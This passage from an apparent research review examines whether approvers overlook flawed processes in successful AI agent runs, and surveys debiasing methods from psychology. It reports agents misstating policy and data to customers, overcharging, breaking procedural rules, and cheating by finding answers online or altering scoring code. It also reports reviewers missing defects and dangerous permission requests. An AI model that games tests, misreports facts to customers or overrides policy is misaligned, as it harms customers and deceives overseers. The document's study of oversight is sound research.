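The violations also differ greatly in seriousness. In one run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked her up and found that she was listed as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The benchmark counted this as a success because the agent had looked her up and had not changed the database. Another agent told a traveler that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., and a third charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. In a milder case, an agent said that basic economy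 tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the customer could upgrade the cabin. All of these violations count equally, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

They counted 178 violations in the airline runs, since one run can have several. More than half, 95, were wrong or unsupported statements to the customer about the policy or the data. Another 50 were breaches of policy in what the agent did or decided, such as offering a customer compensation she wasn't entitled to or transferring her to a human for no good reason. The agent that converts the customer table without a backup belongs with these 50 if the company requires backups.

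### Faults in the benchmark

Some flagged successes reveal more about the test than about the agent. In one, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow her to cancel. The agent refused, as it should have, and offered her a new booking instead. She accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a turn in which to book the flight. The benchmark recorded a success because it expected the database to stay unchanged. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the benchmark would have recorded a failure. (The agent had committed a real violation earlier, when it tried to transfer her after she had refused a transfer.)

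*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a version of the same airline test. Eight had ambiguous instructions, eight had database or grading errors, and nine had official answers that were inconsistent with the policy. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

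Most of that increase comes from good runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, which has no direct bearing on flawed successes. The nine tasks with inconsistent answers are more troubling because, if the official answer contradicts the policy, an agent may be able to succeed only by breaking the policy. The six checks would then flag the agent for doing what the benchmark required. Cao and colleagues' counts don't separate these tasks from the others, so we can't tell how much these tasks add to the 27–78%.

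### Coding runs that pass by luck

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks. In each task, an agent had to fix a real bug in open-source software, and a run passed if the corrected program passed its tests.

Their software labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then merges several other successful runs of the same task into a map of known routes to a solution, and compares the run with the map. The result is a quality score from 0 to 100:

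q = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stage completeness + 0.12 × workflow similarity + 0.10 × structural alignment + 0.10 × outcome,

where each component also goes from 0 to 100. Coverage is how much of the closest known route the run followed. Coherence is high when the agent moves forward from reading to editing to testing, and low when it keeps going back or blindly repeats the same action. Stage completeness and workflow similarity compare the kinds of steps and their order with the map, and structural alignment compares the individual actions. Outcome is 100 for every passing run and 0 for every failing one.

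A passing run that scores below 47 is a "Lucky Pass". Passing earns 10 points, so such a run has fewer than 37 of the 90 points available for process. The cutoff comes from a separate pilot, in which a threshold of 46.4 on a related score best separated passing from failing runs. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a success in which the agent worked the way agents do when they fail. The pilot score, unlike this one, included no points for the outcome. Sahoo and colleagues would have found more Lucky Passes if they had applied the cutoff of 47 to the process alone.

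By their definition, 122 of the 1,136 passing runs were lucky, or 10.7%. The software sorts them into five types:

| Type | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent kept trying until something worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | The agent fixed part of the problem and the tests didn't cover the rest |
| Unusual but valid | 15 | The agent took a sound route that wasn't on the map |
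| Short and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick fix and never checked it |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent went on searching long after it needed to |

The 15 unusual but valid runs aren't really flawed, and without them the rate falls to 9.4%. The rate also depends on how the maps are built. When the researchers rebuilt them from other successful runs, the rate for all five types together was 8.3%. An incomplete fix may be a silent defect rather than a flawed success.

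Many of the score's penalties are for disorder and waste, which are not necessarily dangerous. GPT-4.1 once took 100 steps to make a one-line fix, 57 of them after the tests had passed. That run was wasteful, but it put nobody's data at risk. The short, unverified runs are closer to the missing backup. The software flags missing verification in 94.3% of the 122 Lucky Passes, although 65 of them included at least one verification step.

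The score could also fail to reflect the missing backup. Suppose the software had a map of earlier customer table migrations in which the agents hadn't made backups either. An agent would then lose no points for skipping the backup and could lose a few for making one, because that action isn't on the map. Similarly, engineers judged new damage to the shuttle's O-rings by what earlier flights had survived. Sahoo and colleagues themselves say the score is not an automatic approval mechanism.

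The rates range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Opus 4.5's record was a poor guide to its successor on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 18.7% and produced 17 of the 19 short and unverified runs.

Of the 679 failed runs, 54.9% (about 373) scored at least 40 points, all of which were for process. Each of these runs had a better process score than any of the 122 Lucky Passes. If the score is a reasonable guide, an approver who looked only at results would reject these runs and accept 122 with worse processes.

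### How closely do process and success go together?

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent run a task score for what the agent achieved and a separate process score for how it worked, both from 0 to 1. The benchmark has 320 tasks from areas such as finance, law and travel, with simulated services in place of real email accounts or shops. The researchers tested 21 models on it, for more than 16,000 runs in total.

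Success is evidence of a good process, but far from conclusive. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.466 between process and success, so success accounts for about a fifth of the variation in process scores (0.466² ≈ 0.22). They also report a Cohen's d of 0.945. If process scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen successful run will have a better process score than a randomly chosen failed one about 75% of the time.

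A language model grades each turn of a run for goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification of results (v), and combines them as

g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v).

The process score is the average over all turns. In one lucky pass, the agent scored perfectly on the task but only 0.38 on process, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it came across the answer. A run needs at least 0.75 on the task and 0.60 on process to count as a reliable pass. But an agent that never verified anything and did everything else perfectly would still score 0.80 on process, so the threshold filters out aimless searching more readily than missing verification.

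If an agent takes an action that the task's rules treat as unsafe, its task score becomes zero. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete every item with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. An agent that deletes them without first showing the list and asking for confirmation gets zero, even if it deletes exactly the right items. Cao and colleagues would count a comparable breach as a corrupt success, but here it counts as a failure, so the most dangerous runs never appear among the successes.

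The ClawTrack paper also states that its double threshold filters out "21.2% of lucky passes". This figure is hard to use because the paper gives no denominator. It could mean that 21.2% of successful runs had a poor process, or that the threshold catches 21.2% of all lucky passes.

### Does a messy success matter?

An approver may not care that an agent took a roundabout route if the result is correct. Kirgis and colleagues discuss this objection under the phrase "a win is a win", meaning that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown that it can succeed. They reply that benchmarks are meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that an agent that succeeded by a lucky route might not succeed again if the task changed slightly.

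ClawTrack provides some evidence that process scores capture something useful that success alone does not. The researchers trained three smaller models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. The smallest model reached an average task score of 0.33 with the random runs and 0.41 with the selected ones, and the largest reached 0.55 and 0.64. However, the experiment only compared runs as training material, and didn't test whether an agent that works messily is more likely to fail later for the same user.

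The objection is also much weaker for broken rules than for wasted steps, because a customer who was promised $69 and paid $209 has lost money regardless of what state the database is in.

### When the agent cheats

Agents sometimes succeed by getting around the test. Kirgis and colleagues list cases where agents looked up the answers online, found the finished fix in a project's version history, or changed the scoring code to report success.

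A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how evaluators count runs in which it cheated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs with cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

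The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest for the same model. Counting a cheating run as a success can only raise the estimate, and counting it as a failure can only lower it. The three figures don't measure what share of the successes involved cheating, because a time horizon is a task length, not a proportion of runs. They do show that the same record of runs can produce very different estimates, depending on which successes are counted as genuine. A run in which the agent altered the scoring code may not be a success at all, because the work itself could be wrong.

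### What 100 approvals would let through

Suppose an approver accepts 100 successful runs without opening a single trace. The number of flawed runs among them depends on the definition:

| What counts as a flaw | Type of work | Flawed runs per 100 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Failing any of the six checks (Cao and colleagues) | Airline and shop | 27 with GPT-5, 38 to 56 with Kimi, 76 to 78 with Mistral |
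| An action or decision against policy (Cao and colleagues) | Airline | About 11 with GPT-5, 15 with Kimi, 29 with Mistral |
| A quality score below 47 (Sahoo and colleagues) | Coding | 11 overall, from about 1 to 23 by model |
| The same, without unusual but valid runs | Coding | 9 overall, from 0 to 21 by model |
| A process score below 0.60 (Wu and colleagues, ClawTrack) | Mixed tasks | 21, if the 21.2% is a share of successful runs |

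The second row is calculated from the airline runs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 120 of 200 attempts (four at each of 50 tasks), and 13 of those successes contained an action or decision against policy. Kimi had 14 such cases in about 96 successes, and Mistral had 23 in about 80. For GPT-5, this narrower definition reduces the figure from 27 to 11.

Averaging the rows would produce a meaningless number because they cover different models, tasks and kinds of flaw, from an overcharged airline customer to a bug fix that took too many steps. The same run can be flawed in one row and clean in another. Converting the customer table without a backup would fail Cao and colleagues' checks only if a policy or the agent's instructions called for a backup. Sahoo and colleagues' software would compare the run with what other agents had done. In ClawTrack, the run might get a task score of zero or pass with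 a good process score, depending on whether the task's author had thought of backups. None of the rows is an estimate of how often agents take an undue risk with somebody's data without causing harm.

An approver can't assume that one agent's rate of successful but flawed runs applies to another agent with a similar success record. In 13 of the airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models were about equally reliable on the benchmark's usual measure.

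The rates matter most when an approver is deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions, because flaws accumulate over a series of runs. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the shop tasks, but only 24% of the tasks had four successes and no flagged violations. So about 59% of the tasks with four successes had at least one flagged violation, and the same was true of the airline tasks. On these tasks, an approver who let an agent work unsupervised after four successes out of four would usually be relying on a record that contained a flagged violation.

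## Do approvers overlook a flawed process when the result looks good?

An approver could find the violations in four successful runs by reading their traces, but there are two ways the good results might keep her from objecting. Suppose two engineers each accept the migration of the customer table. The first reads the trace, sees that the agent made no backup, and lets it pass because the table is fine. The second sees the word "success" in the run report and never opens the trace. Both have accepted a flawed run, but only the first has shown outcome bias in the strict sense, because the second never judged the agent's choice.

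Researchers could easily tell the two engineers apart by asking whether the agent made a backup, because the first would say no and the second would have to guess. A study that records only whether people accepted the work can't show whether they forgave a flaw or didn't look for one.

### Code that passed its checks

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is mostly about people not checking an agent's work, or not checking the right part of it. Each of the 36 participants had at least basic Python skills and used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it produced a silent defect. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it over, but they knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could also read the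 code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

In one task, the agent had to add up the charges and refunds of a club's members, and the defective code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total would not have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12 across tasks, so the average depends as much on which defects were chosen as on the participants.

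People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was barely higher when people had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect rather than checking more carefully.

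Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant's checking got. From their counts, the 43 misses break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
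| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Only six misses involved no further checking. Far more often, people checked in ways that were unlikely to reveal the defect and then felt sure of the code. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases, which left the agent to decide what those were.

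The experiment can't show whether people forgive a flaw because the run succeeded, since its defects were errors in the results. Someone who discovers that the code ignores refunds also learns that the run failed. An engineer who discovers that a backup is missing, however, can still have a good table.

The experiment also can't show how much the passing checks contributed to the misses, because nobody reviewed the same defective code without seeing a pass. The code that failed its checks contained different, cruder errors, such as returning an empty list, so comparing the two kinds of task doesn't isolate the effect of the pass.

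### Skill, saved effort and complacency

Some participants may not have been good enough programmers to find the defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and even advanced programmers just 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Skill also can't easily explain why the rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had performed in a fuller test. About 92% did some extra checking in both rounds, but they recognized 31% of the defects in the first round and 54% in the second. One participant, surprised by a failure, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice with this type of task could also have helped.

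Another possibility is that participants sensibly saved effort. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious task more. But this explanation doesn't fit the confidence ratings very well. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure that the code meets every requirement, but most participants who missed a defect were quite sure that it did.

Whether it makes sense to save effort also depends on what the approver will do with the agent next. When the migration has already worked, reading the trace can't protect that table, so its value lies in future runs. Suppose the engineer plans ten more migrations and a loss costs $100,000. After one success, she puts the probability that the agent is careless at 48%, as calculated earlier. If reading the trace would reveal this and let her cut the risk per run from 8% to 1%, it is worth about

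0.48 × 10 × 0.07 × $100,000 ≈ $34,000,

for perhaps ten minutes of her time. If she never intended to use the agent again, reading it would be worth far less. An approver who thinks only about the table in front of her will therefore see little reason to open the trace of a success.

The third explanation is complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it has been working well. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist. The interviewee said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things.

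The experiment offers some evidence that this alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The 9% rate is another reason for caution. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round fixed about 39% of the silent defects. If the failure had only made people alert for a while, the rate should have fallen back to roughly that level, not to 9%. Either one correct task left people less careful than they were at the start, which seems a large effect for one task, or chance played a part.

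### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

The task in the three Microsoft Research studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was closer to approving a finished run, because participants could read a trace of what the agent had done. Each study had twelve participants, and eight people took part in both the first and the second.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

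Three people in that study raised a concern about the agent's process and didn't follow it up, like the engineer who sees that there is no backup and does nothing about it. But they didn't know that the answer was right, so they weren't excusing a flaw because the work had succeeded. They may just have wanted to finish. Four others looked into the details only if something in the output seemed wrong, so they could easily miss a flawed process that produced a good result.

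The second study found the reverse of outcome bias, in that some participants judged the result by the process. Participants received finished answers, some of them wrong, with one of three summaries of the agent's work. Six of the twelve accepted a wrong answer at least once because the process seemed reasonable. One explained that the agent had followed steps the participant might have followed too.

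Their inference has some basis, since good processes and good results tend to go together. But a summary can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried it out correctly. The agent may visit the right page and copy the wrong price. In the customer table example, a trace with a backup, a conversion and a matching row count would look exemplary even if the new table cut off long surnames. Reading the trace could make the engineer more confident in the table without revealing the defect.

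Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, the two types of summary came with different tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added such a list to the trace and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

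| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the averages in the paper. With the new display, people recognized wrong answers faster, but they didn't recognize more of them. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original trace. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it with the new display, perhaps because the list put green check marks beside requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

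The study had only twelve participants, so its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the one for the increase in confidence only just excludes it. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that an approver who opens the trace will find the errors. Participants had the trace, a web browser and about five minutes per answer, yet they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

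### Approval habits over hundreds of sessions

These studies lasted about an hour, while an approver may work with the same agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

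Anthropic interprets the gradual increase in automatic approval as trust building steadily, but acknowledges that some users may only be changing a default setting they never liked. The increase could also reflect a selection effect, because people who were unhappy with the agent's work are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

The interruptions suggest that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention. But people who approve each action beforehand have less need to interrupt, so moving away from that method would by itself lead to some increase in interruptions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have concerned risky steps, but the published categories don't separate these. We therefore can't tell from the data whether experienced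 users would notice a missing backup while everything seemed to be going well.

Later Anthropic research tested directly whether people notice dangerous requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

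Testers had not yet seen a result that could justify the command, and most probably hadn't read it properly. The decline may reflect boredom, or something closer to complacency if dozens of harmless requests led testers to expect another. It may also have occurred because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so made up a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth.

Real approvers might do better than 13.6%, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in that comparison, because it published the figures in an article explaining why it was making automated approval the default.

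### When a machine's mistake does no harm

The studies of agents show that people often inspect the work poorly, but offer almost no evidence on whether they forgive flaws they notice when the result looks good. An experiment with a simpler automated aid offers more direct evidence. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people memorize pictures and then pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. After participants made a first choice, the aid recommended one of the pictures, and they made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

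In some trials, the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong. Trust in the aid then fell by 3.7 points on average when participants ignored the advice and kept the right picture, and by 5.0 points when they switched to the wrong one. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases, and participants could work this out from the feedback, but they lost less trust when the mistake did no harm. The difference was fairly small (d = 0.36).

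The results depended on the participants' own choices and weren't assigned at random, so this isn't a clean measure of outcome bias. Someone who gives up a correct answer on the aid's advice has reason to resent the aid beyond the bad result itself. People may also have switched mostly on pictures they remembered poorly.

There was no matching effect when the aid was right. Among participants who had first chosen the wrong picture, trust rose by 1.9 points if they took the advice and by 1.6 if they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that people give themselves some of the credit when things go well. If approvers do the same, a successful run might make them more lenient about an agent's mistakes without making them value its careful work more.

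Other research suggests that results could count for more when the decision maker is a machine. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomized experiments that compared reactions to the same kinds of action by humans and by machines. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* summarizes the conclusion as "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In accidents, people judged the machine more harshly than the human.

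If this holds for AI agents, the result could affect judgments more than it did in Baron and Hershey's stories about physicians. But the finding concerns harmful outcomes and compares humans with machines, so we can't infer from it whether people excuse a machine's reckless choice that turned out well.

### An experiment that would isolate the bias

No published experiment seems to have shown reviewers the same agent trace with different results. Comparing ratings of ordinary successful and failed runs wouldn't be enough to show outcome bias. Wu and colleagues found in ClawTrack that successful runs had better processes on average, so a reviewer who rates successes higher may be right.

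The customer table would be a suitable case. Reviewers would read one of two traces, identical except that in one the agent makes a backup and in the other it doesn't. Each trace would end with the last command of the migration. One third of the reviewers would then learn that the migration worked, one third that a network fault interrupted it and damaged the live table, and one third nothing about the result. They would all rate the agent's process from 0 to 10. The averages below are invented to show how to read the results:

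| | Success | Failure | Result withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backup made** | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| **No backup** | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Comparing success with the withheld result in the bottom row isolates leniency. Success raises the flawed process's rating by 3 points and failure lowers it by 1, so people are more lenient after success than they are harsh after failure. The top row shows whether success narrows the gap between the two processes' ratings or raises both equally. The gap is 5 points without a result and 3 after a success. Some of that narrowing could occur because the sound process's rating of 8 has little room to rise, so the scale should leave space above it.

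As in Baron and Hershey's experiments, reviewers would have to know everything the agent knew, including that nobody else had a copy of the data and that the risk without a backup was 8%. A separate version could measure hindsight bias by leaving out the 8% figure and asking reviewers to estimate the risk.

Reviewers should also answer separate questions about whether the agent's process was sound, whether to accept the table, and whether the agent may do the next migration unsupervised. An effect of the result on the process rating would be a bias, but an effect on acceptance would not, because accepting a good table is reasonable even if the agent took a foolish risk to produce it. Answers to the third question would show whether the bias has practical consequences.

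The experiment needs two formats to distinguish reviewers who notice a flaw and forgive it from reviewers who don't look for it. In the first, the display highlights the relevant steps, and every reviewer has to state correctly whether there was a backup before rating the process. If ratings are still higher after a success, the reason can't be that reviewers missed the flaw. In the second, reviewers see the run report and can choose whether to open the trace, while the software records what they open. If fewer reviewers open the trace after a success than when the result is withheld, then knowing the run succeeded made them less likely to look.

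Using only the second format and comparing the people who noticed the missing backup would be a mistake. If success makes most people stop reading, those who still notice will be unusually careful, and they may judge more harshly than the reviewers who notice after a failure.

The number of reviewers needed depends on the smallest effect the experiment should detect. The bypass story gives a rough starting point. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average rating on a scale from −3 to 3 was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The reported test statistic implies a Cohen's d of about 0.6. This figure may understate the effect of the outcome, because the version with the death seems to have given the risk as 2% instead of 8%, which should have made the decision look better. A later wave of the same survey found a somewhat smaller difference.

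The effect could be weaker for the customer table because skipping the backup is plainly a bad decision, so it would be safer to plan for half that size. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For d = 0.3 that is 175 per group, or 1,050 people for all six groups in one format. Detecting a narrowing of the same size in the gap between the sound and the flawed process would take about twice as many.

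Finding 1,050 working engineers would be difficult, but fewer would be needed if each reviewed several runs. With six tasks, 175 engineers could each see one run from every cell of the table without seeing the same task twice. Rotating the tasks through the cells would keep an easy task from favoring one group, and would keep the result from depending on a single story, as it does in the bypass replication. However, engineers who see several endings may guess the study's purpose, so the researchers should also analyze everyone's first rating separately. That analysis could reveal only a large effect, because it would have just 175 ratings spread over six cells.

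The flaws could come from real runs. In *Willful Disobedience*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score. Some breaches were slight, such as doing a sum without the required calculator tool. Including both slight and serious breaches would show whether a good result leads approvers to excuse only flaws they might reasonably ignore, or also flaws that put a company's data at risk.

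## Which debiasing methods have worked in other settings?

Nobody has yet run an experiment on reducing outcome bias and hindsight bias in people who approve AI agent work, so the evidence comes from mock trials, clinics, audits and scientific journals. Some methods try to change how evaluators think about a known result, and others change what evaluators see, for instance by hiding the result.

Testing whether a debiasing method works requires a control group that doesn't know the outcome, and many of the studies lack one. Suppose engineers who don't know how the migration ended put the risk of skipping the backup at 8%, and engineers who know that it lost data put it at 15%. A warning that lowers the second group's estimate to 8% has removed the bias, but one that lowers it to 3% has overcorrected. Without the first group's estimate, researchers would see only that the second group's answers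 had changed, and couldn't tell whether the warning had worked.

A debiasing method also needs separate tests for hindsight bias and outcome bias, because correcting the engineer's estimate of the risk may not change the result's direct effect on her rating.

### Warnings

The simplest method is to tell people about the bias and ask them to avoid it. Fischhoff tried this with hindsight bias in *Perceived Informativeness of Facts* (1977), and neither describing the bias nor urging people to work harder got rid of it. Kamin and Rachlinski's instruction hardly changed the share of students who called the city negligent. Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022) describes a similar failure in patent cases. An invention must be non-obvious to be patented, but jurors who know the solution tend to find it obvious. Telling mock jurors to disregard the solution made no difference.

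Conklin suspected that these warnings came too late, after people had read the outcome. He gave 132 online participants one of two cases. In one, a speaker at a political rally used violent language, and people who had attended killed two congressmen the next day. In the other, a student's prank gave his roommate's grandfather a heart attack. Before reading their case, half the participants read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, and a request to read the facts as if they didn't know the outcome. On average, they put the likelihood of injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the others.

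That is a large difference for one paragraph of text, but no group estimated the likelihood without knowing about the injury. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the warning removed the bias, removed part of it or pushed the estimates too low. Because the warning told people which way they were likely to err, some may simply have lowered their answers. The experiment also doesn't test whether the warning's timing mattered, because no group read it after the case.

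The wording of a warning seems to affect whether it reduces outcome bias. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson, Emby and Watt, 2002) tested two instructions in a case about an auditor accused of negligence. As Conklin reports, the weaker one defined hindsight bias and mentioned that research had found it in jurors who evaluated auditors, but it had no effect. The stronger one reduced the bias. It added that jurors have information the auditor didn't have, such as news of a deepening recession, and that using it is "certainly inappropriate and unfair".

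The extra sentences told jurors what they ought to do, which may be why they worked. Most participants in the bypass replication by Aiyer and colleagues thought that results should count, and people with this view may change their ratings only if someone convinces them that using the result is unfair. Clarkson's jurors may also just have been obeying an instruction, which people don't always do. Conklin cites research in which telling people to ignore a piece of information made them rely on it more.

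A warning about probabilities may also fail to address some causes of outcome bias. *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases* (Kadous, 2001) proposes that jurors feel bad when they learn of a loss and treat this feeling as evidence against the auditor. A juror could do this even with an accurate idea of the odds.

### Explaining how it could have ended differently

People who know how an event ended tend to connect the facts that led to that ending and play down the rest. Explaining how it could have ended differently should bring the neglected facts back to mind. In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977), Slovic and Fischhoff had people judge the results of scientific studies. Participants showed less hindsight bias when asked how they would have explained a different result.

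The method has also worked with professionals. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's case history and asked for the probability of three diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct and asked what probabilities they would have given without knowing it. Hindsight bias was less common among neuropsychologists who also had to give one reason why each diagnosis might be right, but the exercise did not eliminate it.

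In legal cases, the results are mixed. Conklin cites a study in which mock jurors showed less hindsight bias after ranking the likelihood of alternative outcomes. But he reports that considering alternatives made no difference to the practicing state judges in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997). Another method tested in that experiment brought the judges' evaluations to about the same level as those of a control group that wasn't told the outcome.

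Asking for too many alternatives can make the bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, used Fischhoff's story of the British and the Gurkhas. In their second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the winning side had been to win. Some first had to list two ways in which the other side could have won, and some had to list ten:

| Group | Estimated chance of victory for the winning side | Difference from those who didn't know who won |
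|---|---|---|
| Didn't know who won | 48.3% | |
| Knew, listed nothing | 58.2% | 9.9 points |
| Knew, asked for two alternatives | 54.3% | 6.0 points |
| Knew, asked for ten alternatives | 68.0% | 19.7 points |

Trying to list ten alternatives doubled the bias. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to people treating difficulty as evidence. Someone who struggles to think of a seventh way for the Gurkhas to win may conclude that there weren't many ways, and that the British were bound to win. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the median rating was 6 for the long list and 3 for the short one. The harder people found the task, the more likely they thought the actual result had been.

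An alternative explanation is that the later items on a long list are weak. One student, for example, suggested assassinating the British commanders. But Sanna and Schwarz, in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, found that asking for 12 alternatives stopped backfiring when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. Blaming the difficulty on this would not have made the alternatives stronger, so the result supports the first explanation, that the feeling of difficulty causes the backfire. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, even contracting the brow muscles while thinking about alternatives produced a backfire, presumably because frowning feels like effort.

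The short list is also unproven. The two-alternatives group did not differ significantly from the group that listed nothing, so the lack of a significant difference from the control group is only weak evidence that the list worked. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

These findings may also help explain why Kamin and Rachlinski's instruction failed. It asked students to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. This encouraged them to come up with a long list, although they didn't have to write anything down.

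Another method is to show judges the other ending so that they don't have to imagine it. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, as part of ten preregistered experiments with a total of 2,043 participants. Their main story resembles the case of the missing backup. Ms. Russel houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version, the river stays low and everyone is glad of the kitchens. In the other, a downpour floods the houses at night and kills a worker and his two children.

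Among participants who read only one ending, those who read about the flood blamed her far more than those who read the other ending (d = 0.94 in this experiment). Other participants read both endings before learning which one had happened. For them, the effect on blame fell to 0.48, and the ending no longer had a detectable effect on how likely they thought a flood had been. This method doesn't require people to come up with alternatives themselves, so it avoids the difficulty that can make a long list backfire.

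In this experiment alone, the drop in the effect on blame could have been due to chance. Kneer and Skoczeń also used a second story, in which a man tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection. In the combined data from the two stories, seeing both endings significantly reduced the effect of the result on perceived probability, negligence, blame and punishment.

### Forecasts and stated odds

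Another approach is to have people estimate a risk before they learn what happened. Writing the estimate down prevents them from misremembering it. Making the estimate early might also keep their later judgments close to it.

Kneer and Skoczeń found that estimating a risk before learning the outcome only weakly reduced the outcome's influence. Participants first estimated the chance of a flood at Ms. Russel's farm, then read either a harmful or a harmless ending and estimated again how likely the flood had been beforehand. The table compares this method with the others they tested on the flood story. Each figure is Cohen's d for the difference between the harmful and harmless endings, so a smaller figure means that the ending had less influence.

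| What participants received | Chance of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
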